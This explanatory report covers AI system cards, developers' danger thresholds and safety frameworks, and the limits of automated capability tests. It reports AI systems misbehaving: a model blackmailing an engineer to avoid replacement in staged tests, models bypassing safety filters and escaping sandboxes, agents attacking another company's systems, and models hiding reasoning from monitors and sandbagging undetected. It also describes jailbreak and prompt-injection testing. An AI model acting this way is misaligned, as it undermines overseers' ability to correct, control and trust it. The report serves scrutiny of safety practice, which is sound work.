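# How AI developers report safety evaluations in system cards, and whether the evaluations suffice for more capable models

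## What a system card is and what it contains

A system card is a document that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, the safety tests the developer ran, the safeguards in place and why the developer judged the model acceptable to release. The cards that draw the most attention cover large language models, which write text and computer code and can also operate software for a user. These models are behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Google calls its version a model card, and people in the field often use the two names interchangeably.

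The company that writes a system card also built the model, chose most of the tests and ran them. Outside readers rarely have another account as detailed. It therefore matters a good deal whether the tests in a card support the developer's conclusions, and whether they will still do so when models are more capable.

### Origins

System cards go back to the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses and its error rates for different groups of people. The rates would be listed separately because a model that performs well on average can still perform badly for one group.

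The public uses a language model as part of a product that also includes filters, standing instructions and monitoring. In *System Cards Go Hard*, a post on the blog of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, Fakier writes that a model card describes the model itself, while a system card describes the model as deployed. Fakier tentatively traces the first system card to DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI introduced in 2022, but notes that researchers at Meta had used the term earlier. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic also began publishing them.

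System cards soon covered more than error rates. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who looked for problems such as the unauthorised imitation of voices. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, in May 2025, was the company's first with a detailed alignment assessment, which examines whether a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Among the results Fakier picks out is one of a kind that the 2019 proposal did not provide for. In staged scenarios where Claude Opus 4 learned that its replacement did not share its values, it was more likely than earlier models to blackmail an engineer.

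### One card, part by part

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training). Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with filters that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and gives vetted organisations access to Mythos, which has looser filters. The table lists the card's seven areas of evaluation, with page counts calculated from its list of contents.

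| Part | Pages | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 | Could the model contribute to a catastrophe, through weapons, runaway AI research or its own misconduct? |
| Cyber | 14 | How well can it find and exploit software flaws, and do the safeguards stop criminals from using that skill? |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | How does it respond to harmful requests, and to users who are themselves at risk? |
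| Agentic safety | 13 | Does it stay safe when it acts through tools and computers? |
| Alignment assessment | 49 | Does it deceive, overstep its instructions or evade oversight? |
| Model welfare | 27 | How does it describe its own situation, and does it show signs of distress? |
| Capabilities | 40 | How good is it at useful work? |

In a short introduction before these parts, Anthropic discloses little about how it made the model. It describes the training data only in general terms (public web text, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card that followed in November, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful difference between that card's summary of training and those in earlier cards.

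The part of the system card with the highest-stakes verdicts is named after the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low. The cyber part covers tests of the model's skill and tests of the protections against misuse. Anthropic tests the protections for coverage, meaning whether the filters block the right kinds of request, and robustness, meaning whether a determined user can get past them.

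The next two parts cover the model's everyday conduct. Anthropic's testers send the model harmful requests, both in single messages and in long conversations. They also count how often it refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harm tests but be useless. Under agentic safety, they test whether the model resists prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read while working for someone else.

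Alignment takes up nearly a quarter of the card. To assess it, Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, reviewed its behaviour in training, ran an automated audit across simulated situations and examined the network's internal activity. Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model always did so to finish a user's task. An external partner also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed computing environment used for testing, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

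The long section on capabilities belongs in a safety document because a reader who knows how well a model writes software or designs proteins can judge whether the claims about danger are plausible. The section also contains a number of record results, which can make it look like marketing at first.

Anthropic has since published two more cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 accompanied the release that the company announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both cards follow much the same plan.

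### What the tests measure, and on which version of the model

Some tests in a system card measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do. An exercise in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, shows why developers need both. Anthropic first asked a helpful-only version of the model, one without the usual refusals, to run a covert influence campaign, and it fell well short of doing so by itself. The finished model refused the task. Models gain the missing ability as they improve, and a refusal protects only until someone finds a way round it. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range it associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. It classed the result as inconclusive because scores appeared to have reached the test's ceiling and the people the model was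 trying to influence were simulated.

A test of a model's tendencies can also give it an incentive to misbehave. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested it on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which it could solve only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 is more capable, so the drop presumably reflects a weaker tendency to break out rather than less ability to do so.

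Developers use helpful-only versions because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still know how. The definition of "helpful-only" varies, however. In the September card, Anthropic defines a helpful-only version as one with no safeguards, but it describes the Opus 5.5 version as a variant with reduced safety training. The September card also describes Mythos 5.1 in two ways, once as having "more permissive safeguards" and once as having none. Anthropic marks which configuration each test used, and readers have to check this before comparing two scores.

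Evaluation results also depend on when the model is tested. Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Anthropic generally tests several and bases its final decision on both the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. Outside testers may receive a different copy from the one customers get. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, examined an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and thezvi quotes Anthropic's statement that this version was stronger at AI research than the one released. Testing a stronger version errs on the side of caution, but testing a weaker one would understate what the released model can do.

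Developers train some safeguards into the model, so that it refuses harmful requests, and build others around it, such as limits on access, monitoring, and classifiers (smaller programs that scan requests and answers). Help Net Security reports that when the classifiers on Fable 5.2 block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity and Opus 5 on biology. A test may cover one of these safeguards or all of them. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which try to trick the model out of its refusals, leave out the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The scores therefore understate how hard the whole product is to jailbreak, and they do not measure how well those product safeguards work.

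Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. Much of it is now automated. In one test of Astra, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to fool earlier GPT models, and counted how often Astra refused. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not contributed to Astra's training, to check that Astra had learned more than a list of known tricks. In another test, the attacker read each answer and adapted, and Astra succeeded only if it withstood all *n* attempts.

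Under that scoring rule, a model that refuses almost every individual prompt can still fail often against an attacker who tries many times. If attempts were independent and a model resisted each with probability *p*, it would resist all *n* of them with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this is about 37%.

### How OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after the date on Anthropic's card. Its system card is a web page that the company keeps revising. It opens with a seven-point summary, followed by sections on training data, OpenAI's internal use of the model, responses to harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection, alignment and other subjects. The description of training is as general as the one in Anthropic's card.

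OpenAI's section on internal use has no direct counterpart among the seven areas of Anthropic's card. OpenAI describes encrypting copies of Astra, monitoring all work in which the model uses tools, and requiring it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. The company tightened these controls after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents attacked another company's systems, as it recounted in a technical report that August. Anthropic instead discusses its internal monitoring and sandboxing in a long appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

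OpenAI's card opens with a change log. On 9 September OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of the alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, which a misconfiguration had distorted. Correcting the card openly is good practice, but people who read it on release day saw fewer caveats. The card's own version of the summary also includes a sentence referring readers to the limits that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) places on the alignment results. OpenAI's separate summary, *Safety overview* (2026), still omits that sentence.

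Google divides the material between a short model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework. In late 2025, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* compared Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 and called the contrast stark. Google had given a brief overview that often mentioned a test without giving the result, while Anthropic had published about 150 pages, though thezvi found several results withheld there too. This is one commentator's judgement on one generation of models, and length is a poor measure of rigour. Omitted results matter more, because readers cannot check a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

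### Card, risk report and safety framework

Much of the reasoning in a system card makes sense only when read with other documents. One is the safety framework, in which the developer sets out in advance what dangerous capabilities it will test for, the level at which a capability requires action (the capability threshold), and what that action is. Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also maintains a Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it meets legal duties in California and the European Union.

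According to the Opus 5 card, Anthropic uses tests of individual models in two publications, the system card and the risk report. A system card accompanies each release and discusses how that model changes the company's latest overall assessment of risk. The risk report contains that assessment, covers all of Anthropic's models at the time of publication, and need not coincide with a launch.

The August edition of the Risk Report is structured more as an argument than as a set of results. Anthropic makes eight numbered claims about the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its account of the possible threats is sufficient. In a heading in the limitations section that follows, the company acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

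A system card can rely on other reports for its reasoning, as Anthropic's ratings of alignment risk show. In July Anthropic rated the risk of Opus 5 as very low. The August report revised the general assessment after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. In September Anthropic accordingly rated the risk as low, and it kept that rating for Opus 5.5 with a reference back to August. The Opus 5.5 card therefore gives the conclusion, but most of the argument is in other documents. The August report also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing in two cards.

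The division of labour also affects how much testing a card covers. Anthropic says that for models that do not advance the frontier, it may leave out costly work such as uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The cards' contents lists fit that policy. The Mythos 5.1 card lists a section on biological and chemical evaluations run with people, while the Opus 5 card lists only automated ones.

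### The rigour that developers claim and the limits they concede

Developers make large claims for their testing. OpenAI describes its internal and external jailbreak testing as rigorous. It also reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, as its most comprehensive alignment test. It reports that Opus 5.5 has the best score of any model to date, but adds that the testing still has limits.

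Most of these claims are comparisons. Five of the seven points in OpenAI's summary compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons are useful for showing whether a new model misbehaves less often than the old one, but they don't establish whether the remaining rate is low enough. A more capable model can also do more damage with each failure.

Anthropic acknowledges that it ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, and it says the same of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Outside organisations also contribute, and their findings inform the company's decisions. METR (2026) drafted the summary of its own findings for the Opus 5.5 card, but Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

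Developers also acknowledge limits to what their results show. OpenAI built its main tests of harmful requests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not describe ordinary use. It also warns against direct comparison with scores in earlier cards, because the policies, graders and test sets keep changing. Readers therefore cannot track progress over several years simply by comparing figures across cards. Anthropic writes that it is hard to tell with full confidence whether a model has reached even the lower of its two weapons thresholds, and it has treated recent models as having done so.

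On some measures, the newest models are also harder to examine than the ones they replaced. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection. OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show that Astra can do this but not that it tends to. Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. In tests of conduct, the 5.2 models more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledges that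 this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it relies in part on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside testing and study of the network's internals.

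## How developers set the danger thresholds that tests must answer

A test result can count as a warning only if someone has decided which results would indicate danger. Developers make that decision in their safety frameworks, often before the models exist. When Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs, and the company wanted rules for abilities that had not appeared yet. Anthropic (2026) recalls in the post announcing version 3.0 of the policy that it addressed this with conditional commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability.

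### From a feared harm to a safeguard

To set CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic, for example, starts with a harm, a catastrophic attack by people who could not have carried it out without help, and then describes the ability that would make such an attack more likely. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

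Testing that ability directly would mean helping someone build a weapon, so Anthropic relies on indirect tests, such as automated exercises, uplift trials and probing by outside experts. The last step is to specify the safeguards, which for CB-1 include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights.

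Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) set out a stricter version of this logic in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, and borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their version, the developer first states its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable indicator of danger, *D*, and a measurable indicator of how well its safeguards work, *S*, and links them with a rule: if *D* ≥ *d*, then *S* ≥ *s*. For example, a developer might decide that once a model solves a certain share of a set of virology problems, its filters must stop a certain share of expert attacks. The developer must show by modelling that the remaining risk stays within its tolerance, and it pauses if it cannot bring *S* up to *s*.

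Stelling and colleagues also want a safety margin, because a model could unexpectedly develop a dangerous ability between tests. Anthropic's first policy included a margin meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged in October 2024 that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not confidently predict it.

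Which harms a developer chooses to cover matters as much as where it sets the thresholds, since a harm it leaves out never gets one. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and said it would handle the risk through other policies, including limits on political campaigning. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

### The definitions

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, contains four thresholds, including CB-1 and CB-2. CB-2 covers novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to making such weapons. With its help, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

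The threshold for misaligned systems depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies to systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and conceal it well enough to make serious sabotage plausible. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

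The remaining threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation.

The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic varies its cyber safeguards with the user's level of access. With Opus 5, for example, Anthropic let users at every level search source code for vulnerabilities, which defenders often need to do, but still blocked the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. The policy's table also omits the threshold for harmful manipulation that Anthropic applied to Mythos 5.1 in September, so readers cannot find all the company's thresholds in one place.

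OpenAI uses two levels in each category. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development too. The table paraphrases the definitions in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
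| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal |
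| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or yields a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the preliminary evidence had added urgency to the company's work on safeguards across all stages of training. OpenAI was therefore still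 strengthening its protections for Critical capabilities when one of its models may have reached that level.

Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. In the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. Several depend on whether a model adds to the expected harm "at severe scale". One of the research levels is close to Anthropic's. A model reaches it when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

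### Which terms a test can settle

Anthropic defines some of these terms fairly concretely in footnotes to CB-2. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes, the "small number" of specialists means hundreds, and the weapons in question could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic compares the team's prospects with what they would be if the best AI models were still those of 2023, much as OpenAI's test for High in biology uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. A fixed date is valuable because, if a developer compared each model only with the one before it, small increases could add up to a large one without being noticed.

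The verbs are harder to interpret. An uplift trial can estimate how much more often people succeed with a model than without it, but Anthropic gives no figure at which help becomes significant, so two careful assessors could accept the same trial and disagree about whether the model meets the CB-1 threshold. "Functionally substitute" is even harder to interpret. The automated CB-2 tests that Anthropic ran on Opus 5 included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered viral shells would package their contents. A high score on such tasks does not show whether a team could get from there to a working weapon without a specialist.

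Anthropic has tried harder to set a numerical threshold for AI research than for any other area. It defines "dramatic acceleration" as doubling the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as the company would otherwise expect in two. If capabilities normally grow by a factor *g* in a year, doubling the rate gives *g*², not 2*g*. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so the effective scale grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet this threshold, because it might not double the rate of progress. Version 3.0 could be read as referring to either doubled productivity or doubled progress, and Anthropic corrected the wording in April 2026 after readers pointed this out.

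Even with that correction, an assessor has to choose a measure of overall capability and estimate how fast it would have risen without AI's help. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling.

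In November 2026 Anthropic gave two different answers under this definition in two days. In the Mythos 5.2 card, dated 9 November, it judged that the model did not meet the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November it stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is going. The definition allows both answers because it covers acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects.

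A few days earlier, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR and based this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though she took no part in that project. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Because that estimate is so close to two, whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends heavily on the baseline. METR also reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. It said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so readers cannot check the calculation.

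### When the safeguards are already in place

Anthropic responds to worries about vague thresholds in the Opus 5 card. It argues that once it has put in place the safeguards a threshold calls for, determining exactly whether a model has crossed that threshold is "less consequential", and that it may discuss the question in less detail. This is reasonable for CB-1, because Anthropic already protects its recent models as if they had crossed. If they haven't, its filters will needlessly refuse some legitimate researchers, but it will not have released a dangerous model unprotected.

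The argument is weaker when it comes to how much risk remains. A rough way to write that risk is:

*risk = P(attempt) × P(safeguards fail, given an attempt) × P(catastrophe, given that they fail)*

Filters lower the middle term, but a more capable model raises the last one, and may do so long after it has passed CB-1. If a new model doubled the chance that an attacker who got past the filters would succeed, and nothing else changed, the risk would double but the CB-1 result would stay the same. Anthropic calls the remaining risk in this category low but not negligible. It still needs to know how far past the threshold a model is, even if the exact point of crossing no longer matters.

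The reply also doesn't work for thresholds whose safeguards are not yet in place. For CB-2, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those for CB-1, applied to a wider range of uses. It recommends stronger protections for the industry as a whole, enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 had not crossed CB-2 and gave it the same protections as Opus 4.8. If that judgement was wrong, the safeguards were designed for less capable attackers than the ones they needed to stop.

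Once a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic must obtain a full external review of any risk report that covers the model and omits information a reader would need to assess the report's conclusions.

Anthropic also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. In the post on version 3.0, Anthropic concedes that this mostly failed, because it was uncertain whether models had crossed the thresholds and so had a weak case to present to outsiders. Less detailed discussion of whether models have crossed them would weaken that case further.

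### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risk at an acceptable level. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

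Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if others don't. A narrower commitment remains in an appendix. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the research threshold, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In April it clarified that it may also pause whenever it thinks fit.

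Anthropic said it made the change partly because thresholds were hard to locate. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

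Another reason was that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels. RAND, an American research institute, describes its strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will require help from national-security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

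All this rests on the argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This argument is serious because the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. Its weakness is that every developer can use it. OpenAI had already adopted a similar position. According to Fortune (2025), it would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a comparable one. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against their competitors' could weaken their standards together. A pledge to pause is also most useful when pausing would put a company at a competitive disadvantage, which is when the company will most want to drop the pledge.

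Anthropic did add a promise to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose similar ones. It also added a rule that if the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. These checks make the reasoning easier to scrutinise, but they do not set a level of risk at which Anthropic has to stop.

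Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals in place of some firm commitments. One goal was to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, after a comparison with bounties on the biological weapons filters. Readers can ask for evidence that a goal this specific was met, but Anthropic can change the goals and grades its own progress.

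Anthropic has since shown that it will slow down without a pledge to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published on 30 November, its chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, to allow more time for safeguards. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days in the same post. The delay is evidence of restraint that critics of the February change should take into account. But Anthropic chose the length of both the delay and the wait itself, and outsiders could not have worked out either from the policy.

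### SaferAI's scores

Weak commitments are common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The study dates from 2025, so it scored a version of Anthropic's policy earlier than 3.0.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found among the 12. It was 54% overall.

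| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the widest gap, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from other industries. Even so, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail something like a dedicated executive risk officer.

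Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers outside their existing categories. Most also used phrases like "may consider" when describing major steps such as pausing development, which make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

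These figures need some caution because SaferAI scored what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring also involves judgement and gives more weight to the presence of a commitment than to its quality. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, is also the benchmark's lead author, and the criteria are based on that benchmark, so a company that disagrees with SaferAI's idea of good risk management will score badly for that alone. The peer ceiling is less open to that objection because it shows what other companies have already agreed to do. It is lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that includes thresholds, where a company that copied every peer's best practice would score only 39%.

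## Automated capability tests and what their scores can show

Developers get much of the evidence for their threshold decisions from automated tests, which they can rerun on every snapshot of a model without recruiting anyone. A program gives the model a set of tasks, grades the results and combines the grades into a score. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. It is mainly about tests of how a model responds to risky requests, but the point applies equally to tests of what a model can do.

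### From task to score

Cybench is a public test of hacking skill with 40 challenges from four capture-the-flag competitions. In these competitions, organisers hide a short piece of text behind a deliberate weakness in software, and contestants submit the text to prove they found the weakness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026 and since revised, includes Cybench results.

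For its cyber tests, Anthropic gave the model a code editor, a terminal where it could run its own programs, and a computer with standard security-testing software. The model also needed a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools and returns the results. The testers watched for refusals and found no sign that refusals had lowered the scores.

The model made 30 attempts at each challenge. Grading is easy because a program only has to compare the submitted text with the hidden text. The model's average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) was 93%, compared with 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5. The share of challenges it solved at least once in 30 attempts (pass@30) was 100%. Both figures exclude three of the benchmark's 40 challenges, which Anthropic did not run because of infrastructure problems and lack of time. If the model had failed all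 three, its pass@30 would have been 92.5%.

Other tests require more judgement. One of Anthropic's suites consists of small research projects, many of them scaled-down versions of its own researchers' work. The model can earn partial credit on each project, and the final score is an average that gives more weight to the better projects and those that cover the most important skills. Anthropic considered a score below 0.6 enough to rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, so a modest change in the weights could have put either model below 0.6.

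Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, results can also change with the order of the answer options or a switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Anthropic also recommends checking AI graders against human experts. Many open-ended tests need AI graders because a simple program can't mark an essay or a research plan by matching it to a stored answer.

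Developers also have to choose whether to report the average result or the best one. In most of its tests of autonomous research, Anthropic reports the best of many trials. On the medium version of a forecasting task, for example, Opus 4.6 passed the threshold in only one trial. Reporting the best result is more cautious when testing whether a dangerous ability exists at all. But the best result tends to rise with the number of trials, so comparing two models' best results is fair only if both had the same number of trials.

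### Elicitation

A score depends on the model and on the prompts, tools and computing budget it is given. Elicitation means choosing those prompts, tools and budget to get the model's best performance. If testers do it badly, they will underestimate what the model can do for someone who does it well.

The clearest example in the Opus 4.6 card is a test of speeding up a kernel, a piece of low-level code that AI training relies on. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model's best result was 190 times with the standard scaffold, which corresponds to slightly less than a working day of expert effort, and 427 times with an experimental scaffold, which corresponds to more than a working week. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools, rather than the model, were limiting some of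 the scores.

The choice of harness also affects comparisons between companies. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% when Anthropic ran it in the same harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own harness, which reduces the gap between the two models from 7.9 percentage points to 0.7. Anthropic used the higher GPT-5.2-Codex score in the card's summary of results, which was the fairer choice.

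Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at low effort, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at maximum. But more effort does not always help. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, the same model scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had performed best on one test from maximum to high. Testers who use only the maximum settings can therefore miss a model's best performance.

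Weak elicitation is a safety problem because testing before release is brief, while users may have months to improve their prompts and scaffolds. Anthropic tries to reduce this gap by studying failed attempts and rewriting its prompts, giving the model examples and a way to keep notes, and counting the highest score any snapshot achieved. These measures are sensible, but they cannot rule out that someone will later find a better scaffold, so a capability score is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do.

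### How much scores vary by chance

Even with good elicitation, a score on a small set of tasks is imprecise. If a model passes a proportion *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of that proportion is:

*SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)*

A range of about two standard errors on either side of the score gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

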